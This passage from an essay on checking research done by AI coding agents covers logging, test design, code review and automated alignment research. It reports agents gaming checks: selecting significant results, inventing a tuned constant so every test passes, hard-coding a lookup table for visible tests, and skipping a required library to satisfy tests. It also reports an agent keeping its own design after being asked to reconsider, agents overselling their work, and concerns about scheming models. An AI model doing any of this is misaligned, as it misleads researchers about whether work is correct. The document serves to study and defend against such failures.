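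The log has to cover every session. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each analysed the same question about immigration 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The study reports on all the runs, but a student could repeat an analysis many times, keep the run she liked and show her supervisor a transcript with no visible problems. The supervisor would need a list of all the sessions to notice that she had left out the others.

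Current agents select their results, at least when someone asks for an impressive one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up time and which participants to include. Asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", four leading agents reported a significant result between 54 percent (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98 percent of the time. A more neutral request might have led to less searching.

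Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data. An agent can draw a chart, notice the largest difference and test only that one. The log then contains a single test, although the agent in effect compared everything on the chart. The number of tests in a log is therefore only the minimum number of comparisons the agent made. A plan saved before the agent sees the outcomes gives better protection.

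Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction to apply afterwards. They rerun the agent on many random parts of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a small p-value. If it picks the analysis twice as often in those cases as it does overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout.

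The correction needs the original prompt, the data and the same model, so it works only for a group that has kept good records. It also doesn't account for a student changing her instructions after seeing a result.

### The PROOF Ladder

Barnes proposes a six-level scale for how well researchers have controlled and documented what AI did in a project. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level adds to the ones below it:

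1. *Self-consistent*: the code and data are under version control, and the project passes tests that cover nearly all the code, ideally at least 95 percent.
2. *Published*: the researchers release the data and declare how they used and controlled AI.
3. *Reproducible*: they publish what others need to regenerate the results, ideally byte for byte, and confirm that they have done it themselves.
4. *Traceable*: every file has a public history going back to the raw data, including full transcripts and a log of what people did without AI.
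5. *Regenerated*: a researcher builds a new analysis from the published paper with at least one different agent and documents it to Level 4. The new results have to fall within ranges that the original paper stated.
6. *Attested*: independent, trusted people or organisations publicly confirm that they have regenerated the results with several agents.

The hospital's wrong figure would pass Level 3, because rerunning the script reproduces it. At Level 4, an outsider could compare the instruction to keep every patient with the row counts, but nobody is required to. The new code at Level 5 might expose the error or repeat it.

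Barnes accepts that even at Level 6, the observations may be corrupt, the researchers may have misunderstood the problem, or the agents may all have made the same mistake. The ladder measures control over the AI's part in the work, not whether a result is true.

The scale also fits private data badly. The hospital can't publish its patients' records, so on a strict reading the project would stay at Level 1, however good its internal records were. Barnes offers the scale as a proposal and leaves open whether checking agents' work to this standard takes less effort than doing the analysis without agents. Vaibify supports only the first three levels. A group that wants to reach Level 4 has to start saving transcripts before Level 1, because it can't recreate them later.

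### Private data, unread logs and withdrawn models

If the agent prints the first rows of the discharge table to see how it looks, patients' details end up in the transcript. Vaibify lets users redact parts of a transcript, but Barnes tells them to check it for private information before sharing it. The student could keep the full transcript in the hospital's secure storage and publish a redacted copy with a hash of the original. An authorised investigator could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the original since publication.

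The volume of material is a harder problem. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, argues that saving every prompt is unmanageable and mistaken, because much of a long session can be dead ends. She would keep the decisions, the reasons for them and the tests in the project's files. That is a sensible guide to what people should read, but checkers need a record of the dead ends to see whether a finding was one of 20 attempts. A group can store all the transcripts and search them only when a question comes up.

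Someone still has to compare the log with the report before the paper goes out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that logging software doesn't make anyone do this. In the hospital project, the statistician could trace each main result to the run that produced it and count how many other analyses the agent tried.

Companies also retire their models. Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini because its usual coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been retired. Even a perfect record won't let anyone repeat a session with a model that no longer exists, but a checker can still read what happened and rerun the code, which is enough to find a bad join. Where a model's weights are available, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends archiving them.

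### Why agents may make records cheaper

Barba has promoted reproducible research for more than a decade, with modest success. Good records take time now and mostly help someone later, so a student with a deadline has little incentive to keep them. She argues that agents strengthen that incentive because they can draft a test, a description of a code change or a note on a decision in seconds, and the next session can use these files the same day.

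In the format Barba recommends for decisions, the student's entry might read:

```
2026-03-09: Keep all discharged patients when adding ages
Context: One clinic writes patient numbers with leading zeros.
  The join dropped its 120 patients.
Decision: Remove the zeros before matching. Stop the program
  unless the joined table has 1,000 rows.
Alternatives considered: Leave these patients' ages blank
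  (they would be missing from the results by age).
Consequences: Rerun every result that uses the joined table.
```

The next agent to work on the project can read this entry, so it is less likely to bring back the old join or remove the row count as unnecessary.

Barba supports her case with a GitHub analysis of more than 2,500 instruction files for agents. Although the analysis was about agents' productivity, not scientific integrity, the most effective files covered testing, project structure and version control, all of which advocates of reproducible research had long recommended.

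Her article is an essay and doesn't measure how much time researchers save. She also concedes that a careless researcher can accept everything the agent drafts, and that a test nobody reads is worthless. The agent reduces the work of writing the entry, but the student still has to read it and check that it is true.

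## Writing tests that a wrong program will fail

The line that stops the hospital program unless the joined table has 1,000 rows is a test. It works because 1,000 is the number of rows in the discharge table, which the student could count before the agent wrote any code. If she had asked for a test after the agent wrote the join, the agent might have run the program, seen 880 rows and written a test that required 880. That test would have passed with the faulty join and failed once someone repaired it.

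### Where the expected answer comes from

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, the program, its output and an oracle, which is whatever decides that the output is correct. The oracle is usually the hardest part to supply, because researchers often write a program to find an answer they don't know. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them. They sorted the oracles by what a person would point to when defending the verdict. In the hospital project, their seven sources might look like this:

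| Source of the expected answer | Example | Would it reveal the missing patients? |
|---|---|---|
| The code's present behaviour | The joined table must have 880 rows | No |
| An earlier version of the program | The rate must match last week's | No, if last week's program had the same join |
| General signs of failure | The program must not crash | No |
| The model's own knowledge | The agent finds 15.9 percent plausible | Probably not |
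| A person's judgment of this result | The supervisor thinks the rate looks low | Perhaps |
| A separate program | The statistician's own calculation must agree | Yes, unless she makes the same mistake |
| The specification | "Keep every discharged patient", so 1,000 rows | Yes |

A badly written specification can be a less reliable guide than a well-tested program. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers mostly judge a generated oracle by how closely it resembles a known one. Planting errors and counting how many the oracle catches would be more informative.

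### Building CLAX-PT against a reference program

*Physics Is All You Need?* describes how its author, the physicist Nhat-Minh Nguyen, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it built CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, already made these predictions, so Nguyen could use its output as reference values. The tests came before the code, and the agent had the correct output before it tried to reproduce it.

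Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent resolved 10 alone, including unit errors, a matrix stored in the wrong order and miscopied coefficients. Typically, a test showed a clear difference from CLASS-PT, and the agent compared intermediate values until it found where the difference began. Nguyen sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had missed. The other three depended on human judgment. Nguyen had to redesign part of the program, reject a constant the agent had made up, and find the right formula to replace it.

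Before the redesign, the agent spent 33 sessions working within a design that could not produce the right answer. By then, three of the nine predictions matched CLASS-PT to within 1 percent, but the other six were wrong by 8 to 86 percent. Those six describe clustering as surveys measure it, with distances distorted by the galaxies' own motion towards or away from us. The agent's design assumed that a blurring effect was equal in all directions, but in these six predictions it depends on the angle to the line of sight.

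The agent kept adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one prediction and made another worse. Nguyen told it the design itself might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it kept the design. Once Nguyen named the missing physics, the agent finished the new version in one session, and the errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent.

The tests had correctly been failing all along, but a failing test doesn't show whether to adjust a coefficient or discard the design. Nguyen now recommends that a person step in after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement. In this project, a person would then have stepped in around session 30 instead of session 56.

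### A tuned number that passed every test

Two predictions were still off by 1 to 2 percent after the redesign. The agent traced the difference to this formula:

P_tree(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) × (1 + Σ²k²) × P_w(k)

Sound waves in the early universe left a ripple in the way galaxies cluster. P_tree is a first approximation to the clustering at scale k, where a larger k means a shorter distance. P_nw is the smooth curve without the ripple, and P_w is the ripple. Large-scale movements of matter blur the ripple, so the exponential term shrinks it by an amount that depends on Σ². The factor (1 + Σ²k²) corrects that shrinking.

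The agent multiplied the correction by a new number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, the worst error across all nine predictions fell below 1 percent, and the agent committed the change. But no derivation gives 0.27, and CLASS-PT contains no such number. Tuning α had masked an error in the formula, which still used the old blurring that was the same in every direction.

Every test passed because the agent had chosen α to make them pass. Similarly, a program that should square a number but multiplies it by 3 instead will pass a test with an input of 3, since both give 9. With an input of 4, it gives 12 instead of 16. The agent's α fitted nine curves at hundreds of values of k, but the agent had tuned it to one set of assumptions about the universe's contents, at one distance from us. Nothing in the theory suggests that α = 0.27 would work for other assumptions or distances.

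Nguyen gives two accounts of how the error was found. In one, Nguyen asked the agent what α stood for in the derivation and whether it had copied α from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it had neither a derivation nor a source. In the other, setting α to zero pushed errors in simpler predictions above 1 percent, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Both may have happened in the same session, as α was removed only 50 minutes after it was introduced. Three lines of code fixed the error by applying the direction-dependent blurring to this formula as well. All nine predictions then passed without a tuned number.

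The project's written rules banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent apparently didn't think the ban applied, because it treated α as a free parameter inside an existing formula. The rules also required tests under other assumptions about the universe, but those tests weren't what exposed α. The case therefore supports Nguyen's advice to test away from the calibration point less directly than one might expect, although the advice is sensible. The pass mark may also have been too generous, since Nguyen writes that errors of even 1 percent can bias what cosmologists infer from galaxy surveys.

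This is one project with one supervisor, who also classified the events. The development log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so Nguyen relied partly on memory, and the session transcripts no longer existed by the time of the audit. A second pass over the log gave the same rating of how much help the agent had needed for 12 of the 15 events. The appendix marks 11 events as autonomous, not 10, and one of the 11 is the introduction of α, which was an error rather than a repair. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study can't show how often a supervisor's advice would have misled an agent that wasn't stuck.

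### Choosing inputs, limits and tolerances

A group can set the expected values and the permitted error before the agent starts. If it waits until it has seen the output, it may set the permitted error to whatever the program achieves. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which Claude rebuilt a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. The target was agreement with the reference program to within 0.1 percent, because the field's two standard programs typically agree about that well.

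For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent also tested its code at only one set of physical parameters, so it missed bugs that other values would have revealed. The hospital student can avoid this by testing on several small made-up tables that differ from the real one. One might have leading zeros in half the patient numbers, and another might have an age group with no patients.

Limiting cases are inputs so extreme or simple that anyone who knows the subject can state the answer. Conservation laws are totals that have to stay the same. Both are cheap to test, but they can miss errors in between. In the earlier fishery example, 1,000 fish become 500 if the program subtracts the 20 percent natural deaths before the catch of 300, and 560 if it subtracts the catch first. Three obvious tests give the same verdict on both versions:

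| Test | Deaths first | Catch first |
|---|---|---|
| No fishing: 800 fish should remain | 800 | 800 |
| No natural deaths: 700 should remain | 700 | 700 |
| Survivors, deaths and catch should total 1,000 | 500 + 200 + 300 | 560 + 140 + 300 |

A test can tell the two versions apart only if someone who knows the fishery works out one ordinary case by hand, including both deaths and catch. Testing a catch of 900 would also help, because the version that subtracts deaths first would leave minus 100 fish.

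Nguyen's question about α can be asked about any constant in a program. The student can ask the agent to list every number in the script and then trace each one to a source. The 30 days come from the research question, but the age of 65 that replaced "82 yrs" had no source, and she would have had to explain it. Nguyen suggests requiring this question whenever an agent adds a parameter. He also recommends a program that sets each tuned number to an extreme value and reruns the tests before anyone can commit the change.

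### When the agent can run the tests

Nguyen's agent could see the reference values. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied agents that could run the tests but not read them. The researchers, all at Microsoft, had GitHub's Copilot agent take an interactive web table built with the React framework and rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts and explicitly ruled out a one-off demonstration. The original program served as the specification, and 222 tests checked whether the new one behaved the same way.

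Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in three conditions, with three runs per model in each condition, for a total of 18. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which ones passed, with a note that they were an aid and not the goal. The third was the same but without the note.

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs that bypassed the library |
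|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165 to 189 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the note | 222 in all three | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the note | 222 in all three | 221, 221 and 222 | 5 of 6 |

A library has nothing to click on until a web page uses it, so the tests ran on a demonstration page. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent wrote at least one of four main features, such as sorting, directly into that page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had never run the tests.

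Ma and colleagues checked for unused code by replacing library functions with versions that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, so the library could not have been doing the resizing. In a Claude run, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A researcher can check an analysis the same way. If the hospital's return rate stays the same after the student disables the function that is supposed to calculate it, the number is coming from somewhere else.

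Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents do not habitually check their work as a user would. A narrower reading is that the tests did not cover the requirement that the page use the library, and the agents often neglected untested requirements. On either reading, the score did not show whether the agent had built what the instructions specified.

Agents without tests delivered real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, so hiding every test isn't the answer. The study covers one task and two models in one product, and Ma and colleagues say they don't know how common the problem is. They also had to write the demonstration pages for the runs without tests, which could have affected those scores.

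### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and hidden tests on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. Each visible test covered one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, without adding any requirement that the specification had left out. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

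gap = visible tests passed (%) − hidden tests passed (%)

In one run, an agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The database could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but it failed when one query needed all three. The hospital program could fail in the same way if joining tables and grouping patients by age each worked on its own, but the program lost the age column between the two steps.

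A more blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the programs in the visible tests through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, and it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search software kept the lookup table instead because it selected whichever version did best on the visible tests.

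Agents in the study passed nearly all the visible tests, and the largest gaps tended to occur in the longest programs. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though not zero.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That name is harsh for much of it, because deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare, and a program with bugs but no tricks would have a gap too. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who saw only the visible results would have overestimated the program.

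Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened by 25 points on the compiler task. Asking agents to check their own work for signs of gaming also had mixed results. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues counted runs that improved the visible score without improving the real one. When the agents reviewed their work after each apparent improvement, the share of such runs fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on one set of tasks but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on another.

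Human supervision didn't remove the gap either. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous supervision passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, because its developers had tested it only on valid programs. The hospital student could likewise test her program only on valid data, so she also needs tests with a duplicated patient or an age of "82 yrs", which pass only if her program stops.

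These tasks involve building software from scratch, so the percentages don't carry over to research that analyses data, but the practice of holding tests back does. In the hospital project, the statistician could invent a few tables, work out the answers by hand and store both where the agent can't access them. When the student thinks the code is finished, she runs it on the tables. If a test fails, she can tell the student which requirement the program broke without revealing the table or the expected number. Once the student pastes a failing case into a session, it becomes a visible test, and the statistician has to write another to replace it.

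### Breaking the program on purpose

A test is of little use if a broken program would pass it too. Barnes recommends checking for this by deliberately breaking the program and running the tests again. Software engineers call this mutation testing and each altered program a mutant. Barnes prefers the term "falsification test" because the changes are deliberate and "mutation" suggests something unpredictable.

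Suppose the hospital supplies the number of days until each patient returned, with 999 for patients who never did. This function calculates the share who came back within 30 days:

```
def return_rate(gaps):
    early = 0
    for days in gaps:
        if days < 31: early += 1
    return early / len(gaps)
```

The agent tests it with two patients, one who returned after 5 days and one who returned after 90:

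```
assert return_rate([5, 90]) == 0.5
```

The student now changes `<` to `>`. The function counts everyone except the early returns, but the test still passes, because one of the two patients falls on each side of the line. She needs a test with unequal groups and with values close to the limit:

```
assert return_rate([30, 31, 90, 999]) == 0.25
```

The correct function counts only the first patient and gives 0.25. The altered function counts the last two and gives 0.5, so the test fails. This test also catches a change from `<` to `<=`, which would count the patient who returned on day 31.

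Some altered programs pass because nothing is wrong with them. If the student replaces `days < 31` with `days <= 30`, the function gives the same answer for every whole number of days, so no test using whole numbers can detect the change. Engineers call such a program an equivalent mutant. But if the hospital recorded 30.5 days for someone, the two versions would give different answers. A person who knows the data therefore has to look at each surviving change and decide whether the test is weak or the change is harmless.

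The weak test also shows the limits of coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. The test runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100 percent, but it can't distinguish early returns from late ones. The first level of Barnes's PROOF Ladder asks for tests that cover nearly all the code. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch an error. SPECTRAX-GK's *Testing*, the test policy of a physics program, sets a target of 95 percent but treats it as a guardrail. Developers should accept a new test because it protects something specific, such as an equation, a known physical limit or a conservation law.

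Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray automatically make small changes to Python code, and Barnes suggests that agents could do this too. Testing every change can take a long time. The student should add some changes based on her own project's history, such as deleting the line that removes leading zeros. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) gives the usual justification for using artificial faults, which is that they are a useful stand-in when nobody knows the full set of real ones.

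Planting faults can reveal large gaps in a set of tests. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on proposed changes to large software systems, used 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions that each violated part of a proposal but still passed the tests of existing behaviour. The original tests for the new behaviour caught 61 percent of them. After the developers added more tests, 96 percent were caught. That score applies only to the planted faults, and real errors may be of other kinds.

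### When nobody knows the right answer

CLAX-PT had an established program to match, but much research code has none. For such code, Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a biology group, recommends first writing a version that is very slow but obviously correct, often with simple nested loops, and then comparing the fast version with it. Another option is to write a short, readable program for a small part of the data, check it carefully and require the full analysis to give the same result for that part. The researcher should write or at least read the simple version herself, because if the same agent writes both versions from the same misunderstanding, they will agree even though both are wrong.

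The guide also suggests reading the papers that describe a dataset and noting what has to be true of it, such as how many genetic sequences it contains and the most mutations any of them can have. The program can then check the data against these facts every time it runs.

Researchers can also test how two results should be related without knowing the correct value of either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains this method, called metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. In the hospital project, the overall return rate doesn't depend on anyone's age, so it should be the same before and after the program adds the ages. It was 20 percent before and 15.9 percent after. This test would have revealed the error even if nobody had suspected the zeros or known the correct rate.

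Other relations are easy to find. Shuffling the rows or including every patient twice should not change the rate. But a program that always gives zero would pass both tests, so the student also needs a case where the result has to change, such as adding a patient who returned. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers also use language models to find relations. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether each relation should hold.

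Finally, the program should stop when something unexpected happens. The Fred Hutch guide includes a standing instruction for the agent not to use silent fallbacks and to end with a clear error message instead. An agent can miss the point of a written rule, as happened with CLAX-PT's ban on fudge factors, so the rule also needs a test. Giving the hospital program an age of "82 yrs" would show whether it stops.

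### Who should write the tests

Agents write plenty of tests without being asked for specific ones, but often to inspect values rather than to catch errors. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six models tried to fix real software problems. The test files contained more statements that printed values for the agent to read than statements that could fail. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4 percent of the problems and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent.

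Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage them from writing new test files. No model solved significantly more or fewer problems. These tests may help an agent see what its program is doing, but their existence is poor evidence that the program is correct.

Even tests that can fail are often too easy to pass. In one case from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes email. It chose a situation where all the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was zero. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the function with one that always returned zero. According to *SWE Atlas*, agents tend to test what a function should do, and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

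Agents' tests are still worth having. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed. The agents' own tests caught 68.1 percent of the faults, compared with 77.1 percent for tests that the agents had not seen. About 5 percent were caught only by the agents' tests. Some generated tests fail on correct code. To remove them, *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) first runs each test on the unaltered program and discards those that fail. This check works only if the unaltered program is right. In the hospital project, it would discard a correct test that requires 1,000 rows and keep the one that requires 880.

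An agent can therefore write most of the test code, as long as people choose the expected answers. The student can take the 1,000 rows from the discharge table and work out the small cases by hand. The statistician keeps the hidden tables and reviews any change to the test files, since an agent that can edit a test can also weaken it. The supervisor can't read Python, but she can say that the rate must be zero if nobody returns, that adding ages must not change it, and that every constant needs a reason.

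## How much of the code a person must read

The hospital student now has tests for the row count, the 30-day limit and badly written ages, but the agent's program still contains choices that no test covers. For instance, she asked for return rates by age group without saying where the groups begin and end, or whether "age" means age at discharge or age today. The agent decided both in the code. People who build software with agents disagree about whether anyone has to read that code.

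### The case for reading

One side holds that someone has to understand the code, because a specification never settles every choice. A researcher writes the specification before she knows everything about the data, and she often doesn't realize she needed to decide something until the program has to do it one way or another. Reading the code is one way to find these decisions. Tests help less, because someone has to think of a choice before writing a test for it.

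A one-sentence request can leave many choices to a coding agent. In *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work*, the economist paulgp asked Claude Code to estimate how shares perform after a company goes public, and was deliberately vague about the method. The agent had to choose how to measure returns, which market index to compare them with, how long to follow each firm, what to do about firms that left the stock exchange, and how to match firms across two databases. After about 25 minutes, it returned an estimate that looked finished. The program would have run without errors whichever options the agent had chosen.

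Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving an AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. Under their standard, at least one of the people responsible must have understood each important aspect of the work when they approved it, but different people can cover different aspects. This is less demanding than reading every line, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

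### The case for better specifications and checks

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, posted *Steps of AI Adoption* in July 2026. It describes stages in handing programming over to agents. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, at step 3 the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what the agents receive, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run while people set the direction. Cherny says Anthropic is at step 3 and moving towards step 4.

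When something goes wrong at these steps, engineers ask what the agent needed to know but didn't, rather than who read the code. They add the missing information to the agent's instructions or to the automated checks, then run the work again. Cherny also warns organisations to make sure these loops work before handing more over to agents.

There is a good case for adding automatic checks instead of reading every line. A person who reads 500 lines and fixes a bad join has repaired one program. A check that stops any join that loses rows also protects every later program, including the ones nobody has time to read. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports that once Cherny had seen a pattern three or four times, he would write a lint rule, an automatic check on source code, for it. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce, and software did not get worse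 as a result.

Some developers take a middle course and review the code's output instead of the code. *how i handle automated programming* describes having Claude write a script that runs the real code on example inputs and puts the results in one readable file for the developer to review. This lets the developer check the code's behavior on those examples, but it reveals little about other inputs.

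The comparison with compilers fails because a compiler translates a language with exact rules, while an instruction such as "by age group" has no single correct translation. Cherny's method therefore depends on checks that catch bad choices nobody anticipated, and such checks have a poor record so far. In the CLAX-PT project, a made-up constant passed every test. Agents also oversell their work too often for their own reports to make up for what the checks miss. Cherny's approach may still work well for an organisation with thousands of users and good automated tests, but a research group seldom has either.

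### Whether later work exposes the errors

People who don't read the code rely on later runs, later studies or users to reveal its faults. This often works, as when users complain about a broken login page within hours. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write that in most fields, later research or real use often reveals missed mistakes. They add that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

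Researchers go back and check the program when a result disappoints them but tend to start writing the paper when it pleases them, so they catch more of the errors that make results look worse. Suppose 100 analyses each contain one coding error, and half of the errors make the result look better while the other half make it look worse. If researchers find 80 percent of the errors that make results look worse and 20 percent of those that make them look better, 50 errors remain, and 40 of those make the result look better.

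A bug can also end the work that would have exposed it. If it makes a good treatment look useless, the group may drop the treatment and never run the program again. In the hospital project, an outsider found the mistake, but only after the hospital had used the faulty results to plan its beds.

Repeating the work against the same automated check doesn't solve this, because the pass rate can rise while errors the check can't detect remain, as with the visible and hidden tests.

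### A company that read less of its code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company as its staff stopped reading much of the code they produced. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

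Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month by April 2026 as in early 2025. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, and the main estimate by He and colleagues of the gain from AI use is lower, about 1.46 times.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed as follows:

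| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A supporter of Cherny's approach could fairly cite this as evidence that people had been reading more code than they needed to.

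He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers decide what to merge and reviewing had become lighter. Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number rises. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of about 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of about 1.8. If a team starts with 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests, or 2 percent, those increases give it 28 in 1,800, or about 1.6 percent.

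Pull requests that fixed bugs rose about 2.6 times, faster than the total. He and colleagues had no data on where the bugs came from, so the extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones. They found that within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

For research, the main problem is that somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change. The company's customers might report a broken page, but nothing at the hospital breaks when a program gives 15.9 percent instead of 20. A research group that has never had to undo an agent's change may have had nobody who could report a fault.

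Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although people merged them faster.

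Bodkin and colleagues measured comments per thousand lines in projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, that rate fell to 36 percent of its starting level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. The rate can fall even when a pull request attracts more comments in total, because pull requests can also get longer. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a person can read carefully and have nothing to say.

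### AI safety research

Relying on later correction is riskiest in research on whether AI systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan to have agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help to assess the next. The product of each round is an estimate of how likely it is that the new system secretly pursues a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research have no such goal, and argue that the plan could still fail:

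1. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers in honesty tests, and judge what this says about the system.
2. People are bad at some of these judgments, so errors will get through review.
3. Errors by agents will probably be harder to find than errors by people. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones those judges miss.
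4. In most fields, use would eventually reveal the error. Here, that could mean deploying a dangerous system, and the first failure could be catastrophic.

Combining many studies may not make their conclusion more reliable, because they can share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each find the new system safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same scoring program and are wrong exactly when it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20 percent.

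Bowkis and colleagues count writing code for an experiment among the "crisp" tasks, where people can verify success, though they acknowledge that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgment calls. That classification seems too generous. In one of their own examples, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model being studied that it is being evaluated. The code would run and its tests could pass, but the measurement would be worthless. Someone who read the code might notice the name at once.

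One reply is that part of safety research has quick feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents work on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper notes that its results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. It therefore answers Bowkis and colleagues on problems that can be measured well, which are the ones they worry about least.

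People can also reply that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, and Bowkis and colleagues accept this, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. If that stays true, early and limited use will reveal many errors before much depends on them. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods proven on weaker systems will keep working on systems more capable than people, and tests on the weaker systems can't settle whether they will.

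Others would leave the checking to AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda and a startup, Recursive, that aim to fully automate AI research, and note that both describe safety as an unsolved problem.

Reading the code wouldn't prevent most of the failures Bowkis and colleagues describe. The hardest tasks they discuss are judgments about what evidence means, and a person can understand every line of an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. But the evidence comes from running the code, and someone who doesn't know what the program measured can't judge what the measurement implies. In safety research, there is therefore a strong case for reading the code behind a claim that a system is safe, even though reading alone can't establish the claim.

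In practice, people seem to be reading less of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### How long reading takes

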